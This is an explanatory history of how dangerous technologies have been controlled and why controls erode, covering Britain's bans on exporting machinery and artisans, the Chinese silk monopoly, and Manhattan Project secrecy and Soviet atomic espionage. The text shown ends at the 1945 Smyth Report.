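# How dangerous technologies have been controlled, from the atomic bomb to AI, and why the controls weaken

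## What it means to control a technology

Technology control is the attempt to restrict who may have a technology or what they may do with it. Governments have tried it for centuries, and firms and scientists have too. Britain banned the export of textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution. The United States hid its atomic bomb project from Germany and from the Soviet Union, then its ally. Since 2022, the United States has restricted the sale to China of the chips used to train advanced artificial intelligence. The motive may be commercial or military, or fear that the technology could harm everyone.

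A *control regime* is the set of rules, institutions and practices that restricts who may have or use a technology. Few regimes rest on a single law. *How Emerging Technology Is Breaking Arms Control* (Nelson, 2022) describes how the nuclear regime grew in layers. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 came first, and a committee of exporting countries then worked out which goods needed export controls. After India's first nuclear test in 1974, the supplier countries founded another group to cover goods with both civilian and weapons uses. Much of this is *supply-side control*, which denies others the materials, machines, parts or knowledge they need. A different policy is to change whether a state wants the technology, for instance by promising to defend it.

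### What governments restrict, and how

Secrecy is the tool for controlling knowledge, but keeping research results secret can also reveal that the research exists. In the early 1940s the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing new papers on nuclear physics. According to a review in The New York Review of Books of David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb*, he concluded that the Americans had a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one.

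Some states have restricted where skilled people may go, because they take their knowledge with them. Britain forbade its skilled artisans to emigrate until 1824. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the United States used grants rather than a ban to discourage senior weapons scientists from selling their expertise abroad. Carrigan (2007) recounts in *Learning to build the bomb* that the feared exodus to hostile states never happened, although the re-employment schemes made slow progress. Meanwhile, Russia trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites, and officials paid little attention because they were watching for experts leaving the country.

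A government can try to control materials by buying up the supply. In the 1940s the Combined Development Trust, an Anglo-American body, took control of uranium sources outside the United States to keep rich ore out of Soviet hands (Steury, 2005, *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*).

Governments usually control machines through export licences. EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls* summarises the European Union's procedure, which is typical. An exporter checks the product against a list that runs from nuclear equipment to lasers and computers. If the product is listed, the exporter applies to the national authority and states who will receive it, in which country and for what purpose. A licence may cover a single buyer, or several goods, countries and buyers together. Exporters can sell to close partners such as Japan under a standing general permission. A product not on the list can still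 need a licence if the buyer intends it for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Lists often set a *performance threshold*, such as a computing speed, above which an item needs a licence.

States have used treaties to ban finished products. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a historical survey by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives the bans on land mines and cluster munitions as examples. Under these bans, states may have the underlying technology but may not develop, produce or stockpile the weapons.

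Finally, a state may accept that others have a technology and restrict only its use. The ban on permanently blinding lasers, for example, still allows armies to dazzle a soldier briefly with a laser. Where outsiders cannot easily see how a technology is used, inspections are needed. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit civilian nuclear plants and account for the uranium and plutonium in them, to check that the material stays in peaceful use. In the nuclear field, these inspections and accounts are called *safeguards*.

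### Dual-use goods, chokepoints, tacit knowledge and verification

A technology is *dual-use* when it has both peaceful and harmful uses. Nearly every technology is dual-use to some degree, so in practice the important question is how much a control hinders peaceful users. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods, moved to add network-penetration software to its list to stop repressive governments from spying on their citizens. But the wording also covered tools that engineers use to monitor and patch their own systems, Nelson writes, and companies objected so strongly that the United States renegotiated it.

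A *chokepoint* is an input that is necessary, hard to replace, and made or held by few. High-grade uranium ore turned out not to be one, though it looked like one in 1945. That December General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, claimed that the United States controlled 90 percent of the world's uranium and thorium, as Holloway recalls in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018). The Soviet Union needed uranium, but it could make do with poorer ore. By Steury's figures, its ore often contained 1 or 2 percent uranium, compared with 50 percent or more in the Western-held ore. It also found large deposits in its occupation zone in Germany once it went looking. Groves had counted only known deposits, at a time when few countries had had any reason to prospect.

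*Tacit knowledge* is skill that people learn by doing and by working with others, and that nobody can fully write down. The chemist Michael Polanyi, who introduced the idea, observed that "we can know more than we can tell." Its opposite is explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and send as a document or computer file.

Iran had the materials and plenty of instructions for building centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, but many of its machines still flew apart. Carrigan explains that technicians had assembled them with bare hands, and a trace of sweat is enough to unbalance a rotor that turns 60,000 to 80,000 times a minute. The engineers found this out by trial and error, losing a number of centrifuges and probably some weeks.

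Even experts underrate this kind of skill. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi recount in The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bomb, because the job would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff. In their 1995 study, *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, they conclude that if weapons design stopped and no new generation learned the craft from the old one, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be uninvented. Anyone who wanted them again would have to do more than copy past work.

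In 2013 Michael Aaron Dennis argued in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that a lack of tacit knowledge will probably not stop a weapons programme, but will make it fail more often early on, cost more and take longer. One of his examples is Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, which opened in 1952. Its designers had all the written knowledge of Los Alamos, but their first two test devices fizzled. They were also trying out novel materials and techniques, so inexperience may not be the whole explanation. The barrier can also disappear without anyone leaking a secret, because, as Dennis points out, equipment can replace skill. A standard method for copying DNA once depended on the one technician in each laboratory who could make it work, and laboratories now buy a machine.

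*Verification* is how parties to an agreement check that the others comply. They can agree on inspections, or each can rely on its own intelligence services. Both methods involve a trade-off that CNAS describes, because the openness that would reassure a rival may also reveal where a state's own forces are weak. States have often refused verification for that reason, even when they had no plan to cheat.

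### Preventing, delaying and limiting

People who disagree about whether a control worked often have different aims in mind. Prevention means others never get the technology. Delay means they get it later than they otherwise would have. Limiting use means they may have it, but only in certain numbers or for certain purposes. For example, some Cold War treaties let both sides keep missiles but capped the number.

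Whether a control counts as a success can depend on the aim it is judged against. American secrecy did not prevent a Soviet atomic bomb, but it may have delayed one, which is much harder to establish. Most controls look like failures if the standard is prevention, but few do if any delay counts as success. The value of a delay also depends on how people use it. Dennis values the slow spread of tacit knowledge because it gives analysts and policymakers time to think and act, and a government that did neither would have gained little.

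### Erosion and time bought

*Erosion* is a control regime's loss of effect over time. Secrets and goods may leak, as when Soviet agents obtained the plans of the American bomb. Outsiders may invent the same thing independently, or find a substitute for an input they cannot get, as the Soviet Union did by using low-grade uranium ore. The rules may become obsolete. Nelson reports that the Nuclear Suppliers Group modernised its control list only in the early 1990s, after Iran had exploited technology that the list did not cover. Governments may also stop enforcing the rules, repeal them or withdraw from them, as the United States did in 2018 with the agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme. A regime can erode completely and still have succeeded if its makers wanted only delay.

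*Time bought* is the delay that a control causes, measured against the date on which others would have had the technology without it:

time bought = (date on which the others got it) − (date on which they would have got it without the control)

Historians can often fix the first date to the day, as with the Soviet Union's first atomic bomb test on 29 August 1949. Nobody can observe the second date, because it is when the event would have happened without the control.

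Experts can disagree even about whether an attempt to control a technology slowed it down or sped it up. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and senior American officials later credited the raid with sparing them a nuclear-armed Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. An analysis from Harvard's Belfer Center concludes nearly the opposite, that the attack set off a far more focused and determined Iraqi effort, which was on the threshold of a weapons capability when the war interrupted it. A bombing raid is not a control regime, but both can be judged by how long they delay a weapon, and on the Belfer Center's account the raid may have hastened one.

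Historians estimate the missing date from parallel programmes, forecasts made at the time, and archives opened later. The Soviet bomb illustrates how useful each of these sources is.

Parallel programmes are evidence of how far others could get on their own science. In 1941 two Soviet physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain its chain reaction. They worked from a paper that Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain, had openly published. In the interview from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Holloway judges that the Soviet Union could have gone on without espionage, though more slowly. He does not say how much more slowly, and the comparison is imperfect because the programmes were never independent. A British report on the feasibility of a bomb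 reached Moscow in October 1941, and the first Soviet bomb followed the American design.

Forecasts made at the time are easier to find, but also easier to misuse. In October 1946 CIA analysts expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they had settled on mid-1953 as the most probable date, and they repeated it on 24 August 1949, five days before the test. Steury remarks that with further analysis the projections became "more precise but less accurate." The gap between 1949 and 1953 shows how far the analysts misjudged the Soviet programme. It doesn't show how long the controls delayed the bomb, because the forecast already assumed that the ore monopoly and the restrictions on exporting equipment were working. The analysts also trusted their ore figures over good evidence against them. A German plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, a quantity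 that made sense only for producing uranium metal. The analysts reasoned that known Soviet ore reserves could not support so large a programme, and kept their estimate.

Later archives help most, because they let historians separate the causes of a delay. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, had first planned for a bomb in 1947, so the test that shocked Washington by coming so early was two years behind his plan. The Soviet leadership caused some of the earlier delay. It knew a good deal about the American project but felt no urgency, according to an account of Holloway's research from the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), and Stalin ordered a crash programme only after Hiroshima. American secrecy may have contributed indirectly to this delay too. Lavrentiy Beria, the police chief who oversaw Soviet intelligence, suspected that the stolen documents were disinformation,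 and he would have had less reason to suspect published ones.

A shortage of uranium slowed the Soviet work. Khariton told Holloway that Kurchatov estimated that 100 tons of uranium oxide found hidden in Germany had saved a year on the first experimental reactor. This is a participant's guess reported secondhand, but Kurchatov had direct experience of the shortage.

### Nine cases, four questions

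The cases run from Britain's machinery bans to the present controls on AI chips, with the atomic bomb, jet engines and rockets at the centre. Each has to answer the same four questions:

1. Who controlled what?
2. How did the control work?
3. How long did it hold? (A rule can stay on the books for years after it has lost its effect.)
4. What ended or weakened it?

These cases are prominent and well documented, so they are not a random sample. Technologies suppressed before they had a name and rules that collapsed within months leave historians few records. The way cases are selected can change a study's conclusions. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990), the political scientist Barbara Geddes tested the arguments of three well-known studies in comparative politics on cases chosen without regard to outcome, and the conclusions changed in all three.

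Choosing the cases at random would not have solved the problem, because a very small random sample can easily be lopsided by chance. *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research* (Seawright and Gerring, 2008) advises against it for this reason. Pluemper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019) found in simulations that rules for choosing cases differ greatly in how reliably they lead to valid causal conclusions. The nine cases here vary in outcome, from a plan that never came into force to regimes that still stand. They are enough to study how controls work and how they break, but not to calculate what share of all controls fail. A single control that held would also be enough to refute the claim that all controls erode.

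## Britain's bans on exporting machinery and skilled workers

Between 1696 and 1843 British law banned the export of certain machines, and for about a century of that time it also banned skilled workers from taking their trades abroad. Parliament started with the frames that knitted silk stockings. William Gladstone, the minister responsible for trade in 1843, wanted the bans repealed. In a Commons debate that year, recorded in Hansard, he noted that the preamble to the 1696 Act called the craft a "mystery", an old word for a trade. He thought earlier lawmakers had treated machine making as a secret that Britain could keep if it took enough care.

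Foreign governments also wanted the workers. John Holker, a Catholic from near Manchester who supported the exiled Stuart kings, spent decades enticing experienced English workmen to France for the French government. He also collected samples of English tools and products, according to *On Early Technology Transfer*, a history from ERIH, a European network of industrial heritage sites.

Parliament outlawed recruiting artisans to work abroad in 1718 and stiffened the penalties in 1750. The Gazette, the government's official newspaper, printed both sets of penalties for people who might not know them. Under the first law, a recruiter faced a fine of up to £100 and three months in prison. The second raised this to £500 and a year in prison for each worker recruited, and doubled both for a repeat offence. An artisan already abroad had six months to come home after a warning from a British diplomat.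 If he stayed, he could no longer inherit property in Britain and forfeited whatever he owned there.

The 1750 law also banned the export of tools for making wool and silk. *Damming the Flood*, by the historian David Jeremy (1977), lists the statutes that followed. Parliament passed more textile laws in 1774, 1781 and 1782, then covered the metal trades in 1785 and 1786, along with equipment for making paper, glass, pottery and leather. In 1799 it made recruiting coal miners an offence. The 1774 laws also covered plans of machines, and the BBC's *Industrial espionage* links these laws to the fear that Richard Arkwright's cotton-spinning machines would reach America.

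### Enforcement and evasion

The government relied heavily on rewards and informers. A customs officer who seized banned tools received half the proceeds when they were sold. A magistrate needed only one witness's oath to order a suspected recruiter or emigrant to appear in court, and could jail him if he gave no security.

The first law had some effect. Diplomats' warnings brought British artisans home from France, though some of the men who had organised the recruiting soon went back. *Industrial Espionage and Technology Transfer*, a history of eighteenth-century Franco-British rivalry, finds that France kept obtaining key workers, machinery and production methods from Britain despite the law.

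A port official could not easily tell a spinner from a farmhand, and an emigrant could lie under oath about his trade. Jeremy found few documented cases of this, but one was Samuel Mearbeck, who reached Boston with his cutlery tools. When American customs officers asked how he had left Britain without swearing a false oath, he quoted a satirical poem to the effect that the man who imposes an oath is responsible for it.

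Britain had few people abroad to watch for offenders. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog summary of Jeremy's article, mentions one exception, an energetic consul in Philadelphia who once carried his reports to a British ship himself so that American merchants could not intercept them.

The law on emigration even kept some workers abroad. According to Hansard, a Commons committee reported in 1824 that many artisans living overseas wanted to return but wrongly believed they would be punished for having left.

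Machines were easier to identify than skills, but customs officers still had little chance of stopping their export. Britain taxed imports, so it had officers to inspect incoming goods, and they could seize a smuggled import even after it had passed the port. As Gladstone pointed out, Britain had no general tax on exports and no staff to open every outgoing parcel. Once a machine had sailed, it was out of reach. Smugglers split machines into parts and shipped them separately. A seized part was worthless without the rest, so the original owners often bought it back at the public sale for a nominal sum and exported it.

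By 1841 there were established rates for smuggling machinery out of Britain. In a debate that February, recorded in Hansard as *Exportation of machinery*, the Manchester member Mark Philips quoted machine makers' figures for the premium, which was 40 to 50 percent for bulky machines, 10 to 25 percent for small ones, and 25 percent on average for all the equipment of a cotton mill. One exporter boasted of having sent out 500 spiral cutters, used for finishing woollen cloth, by declaring them as chaff cutters for farms. When the Board of Trade refused another man a licence, he told the official that his machine would leave the country within 24 hours anyway.

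### Samuel Slater

The best-known evader, Samuel Slater, had served his apprenticeship in Derbyshire under Jedediah Strutt, a cotton-mill owner and former partner of Arkwright. In 1789, aged 21, he sailed for New York without machinery, drawings or models, because a search could have exposed him. He then offered his services to Moses Brown, a Rhode Island merchant who had acquired spinning machines but could not get them to work well enough to be useful.

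Slater rebuilt the machinery with local craftsmen at Pawtucket, and by December 1790 he was spinning cotton by water power. In 1793 he and his partners opened a purpose-built mill there, and men who had trained under him later set up others. Brown already had machinery before Slater arrived, but no one who had run such a mill every day for years. Customs searches and bans on plans could not stop emigrants from taking this tacit knowledge abroad.

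### Licences after 1824

The 1824 committee concluded that it was "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to stop determined artisans from leaving, whether under existing laws or new ones. Parliament repealed the emigration ban that year but kept the ban on exporting machines, so a mechanic could legally move to Belgium and build the machines he was not allowed to export.

William Huskisson, the minister in charge of the Board of Trade, was already allowing exceptions to the remaining bans. According to Hansard, he told the Commons in February 1825 that he had let some articles out, such as hydraulic presses, under a discretion that was "perhaps not strictly legal". Customs officers had testified that they could hardly tell banned machines from permitted ones. After another inquiry that year, the committee recommended that the government continue to license exports that seemed harmless to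 British industry.

Huskisson needed a rule for deciding which exports were harmless. In December 1826, according to Hansard, he explained that bulky machines containing a lot of raw material could be exported, but modern machines valued for their ingenuity could not. The distinction made sense for protecting know-how, but officials had to apply it at a port. Emerson Tennent, a member for Belfast, said in 1841 that he understood the practical test to be whether a screw an inch and a half thick drove the machine, which meant that an ingenious machine could pass if it was heavy enough.

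By then exporters needed no licence for steam engines, but they did need one for the machines that prepared fibres for spinning. Machines for the later stages were still banned. Most tools could be exported freely, and Tennent thought this was the worst mistake, because "tools" included the machines that made other machines. He compared the policy to giving foreigners the tree and refusing them the fruit. British firms could export planing machines 20 to 30 feet long, and lathes that finished an iron beam in hours instead of weeks. Tennent had been told that the category even covered a device for making cards, the wire brushes that straighten fibres before spinning. It cut, bent and set the wires 300 times a minute, and one boy could mind two or three of these devices.

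These tools also reduced the need for skilled workers, the same process Dennis describes in modern laboratories. Jeremy traces how the important knowledge moved from individual artisans to small specialised teams and then to machine tools. The blog summary of his article notes that British policy did not keep pace with this change. After trying for a century to keep skilled workers in the country, officials allowed the export of equipment that replaced much of their skill.

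### Textile makers against machine makers

Textile makers wanted to keep British machines from foreigners, but machine makers wanted to sell them abroad. Makers of jet engines and computers later put similar commercial pressure on governments to allow exports.

The textile makers' case was strongest while Britain was clearly ahead. In June 1825, according to Hansard, Nottingham petitioners told Parliament that if machines could be exported freely, the petitioners would have to leave with them, because they could not survive the competition at home. Cotton manufacturers expected the Continent to follow Scotland, which had bought its first spinning machines from Lancashire and soon made its own. They also feared that foreign orders would drive up the price of machinery in Britain. And they resented competing with countries where food, and therefore labour, was cheaper, while the Corn Laws,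 Britain's restrictions on grain imports, kept bread expensive at home.

Some politicians defended the ban even though they favoured free trade. Robert Torrens argued in 1826 that a country should keep any exclusive advantage it had. Henry Warburton replied that nine-tenths of British machinery was already open to all Europe, and that encyclopaedias printed the designs. Robert Peel, the Home Secretary, answered that machines had improved since the encyclopaedia in question came out in 1821. Warburton called out that the improvements must be secrets, and Peel said that, if so, the country should profit from them for as long as it could.

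Machine makers thought it unfair that they could not sell abroad when every other manufacturer could. The mathematician Charles Babbage agreed in *On the Exportation of Machinery*, a chapter from the 1830s, that the ban sacrificed their interests to those of another class. In the slump of 1826, the Manchester makers said they were out of work and starving while foreign orders went unfilled. They argued that foreign customers they turned away would build their own machines. In 1843 a deputation told Gladstone that relaxing the law would bring Lancashire orders worth at least £300,000, compared with a tenth of that if the law stayed as it was. Belgium's machinery exports had meanwhile grown from £69,000 in 1834 to £236,000 in 1838, although Gladstone conceded that 1838 was a year of unusual speculation.

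The textile makers gradually stopped opposing repeal. Richard Cobden, a free trader with close ties to the industry, told the Commons in 1843 that a few years earlier they would have risen "as one man" against it. By that time every large continental town had English spinners and weavers teaching the local workers. The main resistance came from the flax and linen industry, where some Irish manufacturers were struggling with new French duties on their yarn.

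Charles Hindley, who led the opposition to repeal, denied that the ban was unenforceable. He proposed that machine makers register every machine they built, so that officials could control exports at the workshop instead of the port. He said workers and neighbours always knew when a machine was meant for export. Registration might have worked better than searching ships, but officials would have had to police a whole industry to protect an advantage that most of its supposed beneficiaries no longer defended. The repeal bill passed its second reading by 96 votes to 18. The government then moved its provisions into a customs bill, as The Spectator reported that week, and the ban ended the same year.

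### How much time the bans bought

Jeremy concludes from the Board of Trade's records that the policy became more contradictory and less enforceable over time, despite the ingenuity of the officials who ran it. It is harder to establish how much the policy delayed foreign industry.

Arkwright patented his spinning machine in 1769 and Slater had a version running in the United States in December 1790, so the laws cannot have delayed American water-powered cotton spinning by more than about 21 years. The actual delay must have been shorter, because the technology would have taken time to cross the Atlantic even without the laws, and the War of Independence fell in between. *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* (1973), Jeremy's earlier article on the Philadelphia region, found that market forces and technical constraints affected the timing, as did deliberate efforts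 to help or hinder the transfer.

In the last years of the ban, continental mill owners could get British machinery by paying smugglers, so the ban worked like a tax. Gladstone estimated that repeal would save these buyers only 5 to 10 percent on a machine, after transport and import duty. Opponents of repeal themselves estimated that machinery made up no more than 5 percent of the value of the goods it produced. On those figures, the ban added at most half a percent to the cost of foreign cloth.

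Gladstone had an incentive to choose low numbers because he wanted his bill to pass. Tennent described a new linen mill in Ghent that had cost £8 a spindle, when better machinery cost £5 or less in Belfast. The handicap was probably also larger in earlier decades. In a May 1826 debate recorded in Hansard, the Staffordshire member Edward Littleton said that all the copies of British machines abroad were imperfect and needed British workmen to repair them. He expected foreigners to take a long time to catch up if British machines could not be exported freely. He was defending the ban, but his claim fits the trouble Moses Brown had with his machines before Slater arrived.

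The ban may also have sped up the growth of foreign machine making. Tennent believed it had given continental workshops an incentive they might otherwise never have had, because it shielded them from British competition. What happened after Britain partly relaxed the ban supports his view. Machine makers told Gladstone that Zurich had given up making cotton machinery once Lancashire could export it, and the Belgian minister reported that his country's makers were losing business in the types of machinery that Britain now allowed to be exported. In its last decades, the policy probably cost foreign textile makers a little money and helped foreign machine makers establish themselves.

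### The Chinese silk monopoly

China kept silk making from the West for centuries, although its monopoly has no agreed dates. People in China raised silkworms from at least the fourth millennium BCE, but for most of that time few outsiders knew of silk or wanted to make it. It is therefore fairer to count from the growth of Silk Road trade around 100 BCE. Estimates of when the monopoly ended range from about 200 to 600 CE, which gives it a length of three to seven centuries. The length also depends on the region, because silk farming reached Korea by the third century CE or earlier, and Japan soon afterwards, but the Byzantine Empire obtained silkworm eggs only in the sixth century. The contemporary historian Procopius credited monks with bringing the eggs to the emperor Justinian.

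Chinese emperors seem to have punished with death anyone who revealed how silk was made or exported silkworms. These penalties are unlikely to be the only reason the secret lasted, because smugglers stood to gain enormous rewards. A more important reason was probably that China could sell silk cloth widely without revealing how to make it. A Roman could not learn from the cloth that an insect had made it, whereas a mechanic could learn a good deal by taking a British machine apart. Even someone who knew the secret needed live eggs, mulberry leaves and the skill to raise the worms, and few travellers made the whole journey between China and the Mediterranean. But silkworms multiply, so one theft could supply a whole industry. Once the Byzantine emperors had silkworms, they confined silk making to imperial workshops and held a European monopoly of their own for several centuries.

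## The secrecy of the Manhattan Project and the Soviet bomb

Physicists tried to keep the science of the atomic bomb secret before any government did. In 1933 Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist who had recently fled Nazi persecution for England, realised that a nucleus struck by one neutron might release two. Each could strike another nucleus, and the resulting *chain reaction* would release enormous energy. Szilárd knew of no element in which this would happen, but he patented the idea in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret.

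Accounts differ on what Szilárd wanted from the patent. Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), describes it as the only way a scientist could then restrict the use of his work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), which summarises Katja Grace's study of Szilárd, finds it unclear whether he meant to hide the idea or bring it to the military's attention, and concludes that the patent did neither.

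### Self-censorship among physicists

In 1935 Szilárd proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work, and the mechanisms he had in mind at the time would have failed. They also suspected that he wanted to make money from his patents, and considered secrecy contrary to science.

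In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered *fission*, the splitting of a uranium nucleus by a neutron, and he published almost at once. According to Toby Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), only Szilárd and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had thought of a neutron chain reaction before then. Once the news spread in January 1939, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each had the same idea within about a week.

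Szilárd, by now in New York, asked Fermi to keep fission work quiet, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Fermi doubted that fission released enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. He thought caution meant playing down the possibility, while Szilárd thought it meant assuming that a chain reaction would happen.

On 2 February 1939 Szilárd wrote to Joliot-Curie in Paris that physicists might have to withhold their results, and that he would cable if the Americans agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Paris, mentioning his own fission experiments but not secrecy. Joliot-Curie's team now knew it had a competitor, and when no cable came, it assumed Szilárd had dropped the idea. In March the team reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

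Szilárd and Fermi had found the same thing in separate experiments at Columbia University. Szilárd had paid for his with borrowed money, according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history page. The Columbia physicists sent their papers to the journal on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Fermi still thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority and asked the journal to delay printing.

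Szilárd's friends then organised a wider agreement. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Meanwhile, the authors would circulate manuscripts among laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists and a rival group in Washington promised support. Niels Bohr, the leading Danish physicist, agreed to cooperate although he doubted that the plan would work.

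The French refused, and Weart gives several reasons. Joliot-Curie believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and no leading American had written to him about the plan. His team feared losing credit for its discoveries, and with it the money to develop nuclear power, which seemed much closer than a bomb. The French also expected copies of the manuscripts to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. An erroneous American press release had also led them to believe that a Washington group had already announced their result, when that group had actually observed a harmless side effect of fission.

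On 22 April *Nature* published the team's estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. A British physicist decided to warn his government, and German scientists wrote to the German War Office and education ministry. By the end of the month the German War Office had a secret nuclear project.

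Weart thinks Szilárd's plan came very close to success. Ord is more doubtful, because the chain reaction was easy to think of once fission was public. Both can be right, because nobody could have hidden the idea, but counting the neutrons fission released took ingenuity and a strong radioactive source, and only the groups in Paris and New York were then doing it. If the French had agreed to the plan, it might have delayed the official programmes by some months.

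When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. When Szilárd pressed Washington for a policy in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves. Szilárd had already held back his own paper on how to build a reactor. He now asked Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that graphite would work as a *moderator*, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper, but the head of his department persuaded him to withhold it.

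Weart suggests that the decision to withhold Fermi's graphite measurement might have changed the war. German scientists later measured graphite themselves, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, a rare moderator that they never had enough of. But Ord reports that Soviet physicists reached the correct conclusion about graphite and published it in an American journal in 1940. The countries that could have used the finding seem not to have noticed it, so they might have overlooked Fermi's measurement too.

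In June 1940 two Berkeley physicists published the discovery of neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium, without seeing its connection to fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then used his seat on a National Academy of Sciences committee to ask journal editors to send him papers on fission before publication. His committee would approve the harmless papers and circulate the rest to a few readers, and the authors would eventually get credit under the original date. Within weeks Breit's committee controlled all American publication on fission, without any government involvement.

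MIRI's summary concludes that Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the German project somewhat, but may have made little difference because the Germans fell far behind for unrelated reasons. The resulting gap in American journals was itself a clue, and it led Flyorov to write to Stalin. But Soviet leaders had other warnings. In September 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, had sent Moscow a summary of the British report on the feasibility of a bomb. A scholarly review of Holloway's book, *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb*, credits Beria with first drawing Stalin's attention to the Western plans, in early 1942. Flyorov's letter therefore probably confirmed what Soviet intelligence already knew.

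### The wartime system

The US Army took charge of the bomb project in 1942 and called it the Manhattan Project. Alex Wellerstein's *Restricted Data*, a history of American nuclear secrecy reviewed by Shapin (2021) in *Loose Talk*, starts with the project's security system. The army vetted staff, fenced off its sites and censored communications. Above all, it used *compartmentalisation*, telling people only what they needed to know for their jobs. The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944. Wellerstein guesses that before Hiroshima perhaps 1 percent of its employees knew they were working on an atomic weapon.

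General Groves wanted to keep knowledge of the bomb from all other nations, so that the United States would come out of the war as the only nuclear power. He also kept it from most American politicians. Seven members of Congress officially knew of the bomb as the project neared success, and Harry Truman learned of it only when he became president in April 1945. The secrecy was partly because the project's leaders feared that Congress would stop funding an expensive gamble. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay on the project's spies, argues that the leaders put avoiding political oversight ahead of preventing espionage.

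Compartmentalisation was weakest at Los Alamos, where it mattered most. Oppenheimer, the scientific director, told Groves that the laboratory could not make technical progress unless its scientists talked across specialties, and Groves relented. The leaders of the research divisions then shared problems and results at regular colloquia.

The army could not vet its scientists strictly. Groves knew that some of them had communist links, but he did not equate left-wing views with disloyalty, and he could not have replaced them easily. According to Shapin, he worried more about careless talk than about Soviet spies. Catching spies was harder because several agencies shared the work.

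Groves backed up the secrecy with the uranium monopoly. Ord says the United States and Britain controlled about 90 percent of the world's high-grade ore by the end of the war, which is a narrower claim than the one Groves made. Ord also thinks low-grade ore was too plentiful for that control to last.

The United States was sending the Soviet Union huge quantities of supplies under the Lend-Lease programme, and Moscow used the same channel to ask for reactor materials, including a kilogram of purified uranium. Refusing an ally was awkward, so Washington agreed to send the uranium but deliberately supplied an impure sample. By February 1945 Moscow also knew, probably from the British diplomat Donald Maclean, that its allies were buying up uranium ore. The Soviet leadership thus had evidence that the monopoly was aimed at the Soviet Union.

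### The spies

Soviet agents collected about 10,000 pages of technical material on the bomb. Two physicists at Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, supplied the most important parts.

Fuchs, a German communist, had fled to Britain from the Gestapo. He joined the British bomb programme in 1941, began passing its secrets to the Soviet Union, and moved to Los Alamos with a British team in August 1944. He gave the Soviets a very detailed account of the plutonium bomb and data on one method of enriching uranium. He seems to have known less about how the Americans produced plutonium. When the British arrested him in 1950, the head of the American atomic energy agency said Fuchs had been "in the middle" of things.

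Hall was the youngest physicist on the project. In 1944, aged 19, he approached a Soviet representative in New York and offered his help. He described the plutonium bomb and how to purify plutonium, and later passed on methods for enriching uranium.

Alan Nunn May, a British physicist working on the Canadian side of the project, gave the Soviets documents, data on a reactor, and tiny samples of enriched uranium. David Greenglass, a machinist at Los Alamos, described components of the plutonium bomb and once supplied an actual part. He could report on what his workshop made but lacked Fuchs's understanding of the theory of the whole weapon.

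Most of the spies acted from political conviction. Ord writes that Soviet recruiters rarely offered physicists money and had more success appealing to the good of the world. Fuchs had joined the Communist Party because he thought the Social Democrats had failed to oppose Hitler. He later accepted Soviet money, he said, to prove his loyalty. Hall, also a communist, told his Soviet contact that only the Soviet Union could be trusted with the bomb. Since nobody could take the bomb away from the other countries, he wanted the Soviets to know enough to resist blackmail at a peace conference. Greenglass also had a family connection, since his courier, Julius Rosenberg, was his communist brother-in-law.

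Spies' accounts of their motives call for some caution. Fuchs said in his confession to the British that his conscience had turned him against communism, but after his release he told Soviet agents in Moscow that bourgeois ideas had misled him for a time and that he had since corrected himself.

The list of spies may still be incomplete. Historians took more than seventy years to identify Oscar Seborer, who passed on information about the bomb's design between 1944 and 1946, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019). American codebreakers had caught Fuchs in 1949 by matching details in decrypted Soviet cables to his career, but this was too late to affect the first Soviet bomb.

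### The Smyth Report

Days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government published a history of the project, which the physicist Henry Smyth had written at Groves's request. It explained how the project had worked, including the general methods of enriching uranium and making plutonium, but left out key details of the plutonium bomb. By the end of 1946, the book had sold more than 103,000 copies, and Soviet scientists had a Russian translation.

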